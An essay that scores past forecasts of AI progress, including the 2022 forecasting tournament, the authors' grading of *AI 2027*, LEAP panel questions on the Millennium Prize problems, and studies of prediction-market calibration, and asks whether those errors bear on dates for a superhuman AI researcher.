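Scoring every forecast in a set chosen before the outcomes are known is a fairer test than collecting famous predictions, because a collection's results depend on which predictions the collector included. Several groups have run such tests since 2022, and in most of them AI improved faster than people had expected. There are important exceptions, some of which concern the automation of AI research.

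### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI forecasts with the institute, explains that the tournament encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's accuracy. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

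The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, that had outcomes by 2025. Four of them asked about AI milestones. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
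| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, since faster progress in language models could bring about all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If they occurred together as often as the figures allow, the chance would be about 1 in 43 (2.3%). The superforecasters did badly either way, but their result is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

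Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

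By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and carbon capture, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about carbon capture. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to optimism about technology in their own field, as well as to their knowledge of it.

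### The authors' grades for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, contained enough dated numbers for its authors to grade. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each of its 2025 predictions a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so its pace was about a third.

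Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo gave roughly 65% as the overall result. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but they considered this a worse measure. In July 2026 they added that a preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75%.

The scenario has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, by the same arithmetic, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

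Some items were easy to grade. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, while the best actual model reached 74.5%. OpenAI earned $18 billion a year in the scenario and actually earned about $20 billion. Other grades depended on the authors' choices. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

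The prediction closest to an SAR was about how much AI speeds up AI research, and the speed-up was behind schedule. Nobody had measured it directly, so Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with their own estimates. They had lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their new figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original figure for the beginning of the scenario. An outsider with a different view of how useful AI was in 2025 could have graded this prediction differently.

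The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, and counted two right, five partly right and three wrong. Even if those grades are honest, its success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how much credit the partly right predictions get.

### Eighteen months of forecasts compared

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

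Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but two of Todd's five formal forecasts were still far too low. The other three were within the stated range. In August 2025 Todd joined the LEAP panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misread low scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has gained only two points may be about to gain ten.

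Forecasts of revenue were too low, as were forecasts of test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on total output or employment.

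Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and the conclusion favors the position Todd took in March 2025, that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Evidence from a slightly earlier period is less one-sided. In the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Epoch AI's reviewer suspected that some participants had assumed the test would be hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores.

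Ajeya Cotra did worse, and in the other direction. Cotra's December 2024 forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, according to her own report on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A week after the forecast, OpenAI announced a jump on FrontierMath from about 2% to about 24%. Cotra's revenue forecast was too low. She expected the leading companies' revenue to reach about $17 billion a year, and it reached about $30.5 billion.

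Benchmark forecasts for 2025 were roughly right or somewhat too high, while many of those for 2026 were much too low. One likely reason is that progress sped up in between, since METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to late 2025. If so, forecasters erred partly because they did not foresee an acceleration, which anyone forecasting self-reinforcing research has to predict correctly.

Todd's rule for company leaders doesn't narrow a forecast much. OpenAI set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which was then 29 months away. Under the rule, the researcher could arrive any time from March 2028 to January 2033.

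### A worked case: the Millennium Prize problems

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked its panellists how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The three groups gave similar probabilities.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. The forecasting question covers both solving and assisting, so the division of credit doesn't affect the score.

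With the outcome now a yes for all three dates, the median expert's Brier scores (lower is better) are:

| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert's probability | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The most confident quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance for 2030, so they scored 0.25 (the score for a coin toss) or better. The least confident quarter gave 10% or less and scored 0.81 or worse. Todd, who gave 7% for the end of 2027, scored 0.86. He cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

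These scores are poor, but they amount to a single test, because one solution settled all three dates.

The experts' probabilities for 2027 and 2030 look close to the historical base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution, by anyone, is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%. A forecaster would get roughly the first two figures by assuming that mathematics would continue at its old pace and that AI would help with whatever people solved. Many of the less confident panellists cited the historical record, while most of the confident ones ignored it or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

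The confident panellists often relied on a company leader's forecast instead. In January 2025 the chief executive of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. A rival company solved it after 20 months, so the forecast was only slightly too early, which fits Todd's rule. Some panellists had dismissed such statements as corporate talk, and one quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

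A dispute over wording could still reverse the scores. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many panellists with low forecasts thought this made a success by 2027 almost impossible. They seem to have treated the award as the test, although the question asks about solving a problem. If the award were the test, the answer for 2027 would be no, and the median expert's score for that date would improve from 0.81 to 0.01. Mathematics is one of the easiest fields in which to tell whether AI has succeeded, so a question about an SAR would leave much more room for such disputes.

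### Cotra's probabilities for the end of 2026

In January 2026 Cotra also gave probabilities for several extreme milestones. The most relevant was near-full automation of AI research, which Cotra defined to mean that if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra gave a 10% chance of reaching this milestone by 31 December 2026.

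Cotra gave a 5% chance to an AI better than the leading expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could sustain and expand itself and its physical infrastructure if all humans died, and 0.5% to a permanent loss of control over AI. METR found in October that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training, so it is very unlikely that any of these will happen in the remaining weeks.

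If none does, readers will learn very little from these four forecasts on New Year's Day. Cotra's average Brier score on them will be about 0.003, which is nearly perfect, but someone who gave every event a 0% chance would score even better, and neither would have shown any skill at timing. On the automation question, a failure to arrive would favour a sceptic who said 1% over Cotra by only 1.1 to one.

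The more ordinary predictions are a better test. Cotra's median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annual revenue of $110 billion in December, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion by July. The forecast is therefore likely to be too low, as Cotra's revenue forecast for 2025 was.

Cotra also listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do, including organising a typical wedding with 100 guests and writing from scratch a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. The autumn's results make the prediction about papers look wrong. Cotra had expected to get about one of the five wrong, so a single miss would not suggest poor calibration, but it would be another case in which AI progressed faster in mathematics than a well-informed forecaster expected.

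### A million resolved questions

AI forecasts are a small sample, and many of them depend on the same few developments. A 2026 study in the journal PNAS by Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University tested collective forecasting on a much larger scale. Its preprint, *The knowability of the future*, covers about a million forecasts from Metaculus and three markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, where people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. The questions span ten years and twelve subjects, with horizons from a few hours to several years.

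Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) reports that the forecasts were very well calibrated overall. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that this was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen. Early forecasts can therefore be trustworthy as probabilities but contain little information about which events will happen.

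These results don't show how reliable a two-year forecast is, because a quarter of the way through a contract might be an hour or six months after it opened. Good calibration across a million questions also doesn't guarantee good calibration on each subject. According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the probability of election-related events.

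The result for technology seems to conflict with Todd's finding that people underestimated AI. The form of the questions may explain the difference. Many technology contracts depend on whether something will happen before a deadline, such as a company releasing a product, and projects often run late. "Will an SAR arrive by the end of 2027?" is also a deadline question. On benchmark questions, forecasters predict how high a score will go, and AI scores have risen quickly. The two kinds of forecast could easily err in opposite directions.

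### Whether the error carries over to a superhuman AI researcher

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but this doesn't show that their predicted dates for an SAR are also too late. The date of a milestone depends on both how fast AI is improving and how much improvement the milestone requires. Benchmark forecasts mostly test forecasters' views of the speed, and are much weaker evidence of whether they are right about how much improvement an SAR requires.

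An error about the speed of AI progress does carry over to forecasts of AGI. If an expert in 2026 expects AGI in 2050, but AI is improving twice as fast as the expert assumes, the wait shrinks from 24 years to 12 and the expected date moves to 2038. Assuming the yearly chance of arrival stays constant until AGI arrives, the chance of it arriving within two years rises from about 6% to 11%. This is a good reason to discount very low probabilities from people whose past forecasts were too slow, but it isn't enough to move the expected date from 2050 to 2027.

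The results in mathematics make a stronger case, because they were achievements in their own right rather than points on a scale. The AI researchers in the December 2024 survey expected a solution to a Millennium-type problem to take about 29 years, and it took less than two. Some LEAP panellists had said that such problems would require deep conceptual breakthroughs or an entirely new kind of AI. People make the same argument about an SAR, and its failure in mathematics should make them less sure of it. But this was one of the largest errors on record. Dividing the LEAP panel's AGI forecast by the same factor, about 17, would put AGI less than two years away, though nobody has given a good reason to expect the errors to be equal.

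An error about how fast AI improves can also cancel out an error about how much improvement a milestone requires. If both are twice what a forecaster expected, the date doesn't change. There is some evidence that this happens. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath more than three years before Todd expected it to come close, yet in Epoch AI's trials that autumn, leading models still fell short of what Epoch expects from its employees. A forecaster in 2022 who was told that AI would win gold at the Olympiad in 2025 might well have expected it to be able to do most office work by then too.

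Forecasts of AI's effect on research are more relevant than benchmark forecasts, and they have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* expected AI to speed up research sooner than it did in 2025, according to the forecasters' own grading. In August 2026, models from the same group, which specialises in this question, gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report three months later. The later error was an underestimate, which is more worrying for anyone who expects a long delay.

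A forecast can depend as much on how a milestone is defined as on how fast AI is expected to progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, which Hadshar also reports, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, despite the extra 20 years, when the definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally deep transformation. Correcting their view of AI progress would not show which of these milestones an SAR most resembles.

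Skill at short-term forecasts may not transfer to other kinds of forecast either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their views about catastrophic risks by 2100. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. One such kind is the conditional forecast, which asks what will happen if something else happens first. The AI Futures Project's forecast of an SAR in 2027 looks much less far ahead than 2100, but it is conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown.

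Even where a correction is justified, it should depend on the forecaster. Forecasters who have already accounted for the faster progress of 2026 would count it twice if they also moved their dates earlier to make up for past slowness. The AI Futures Project's graded record supports moving its dates later, because reality moved at 65–75% of its scenario's pace. Adjusting its 14-month wait for an SAR to that pace gives a date between about June and August 2028. Speeding up the LEAP panel's forecast twofold, as in the example above, gives 2038 for AGI. These corrections bring the two groups closer but leave ten years between them, largely because they forecast different milestones and disagree about how much improvement is still needed.

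The tournament's question about AGI is among the next to come due, in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts in the field gave 9%, though only five of them answered. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to one.
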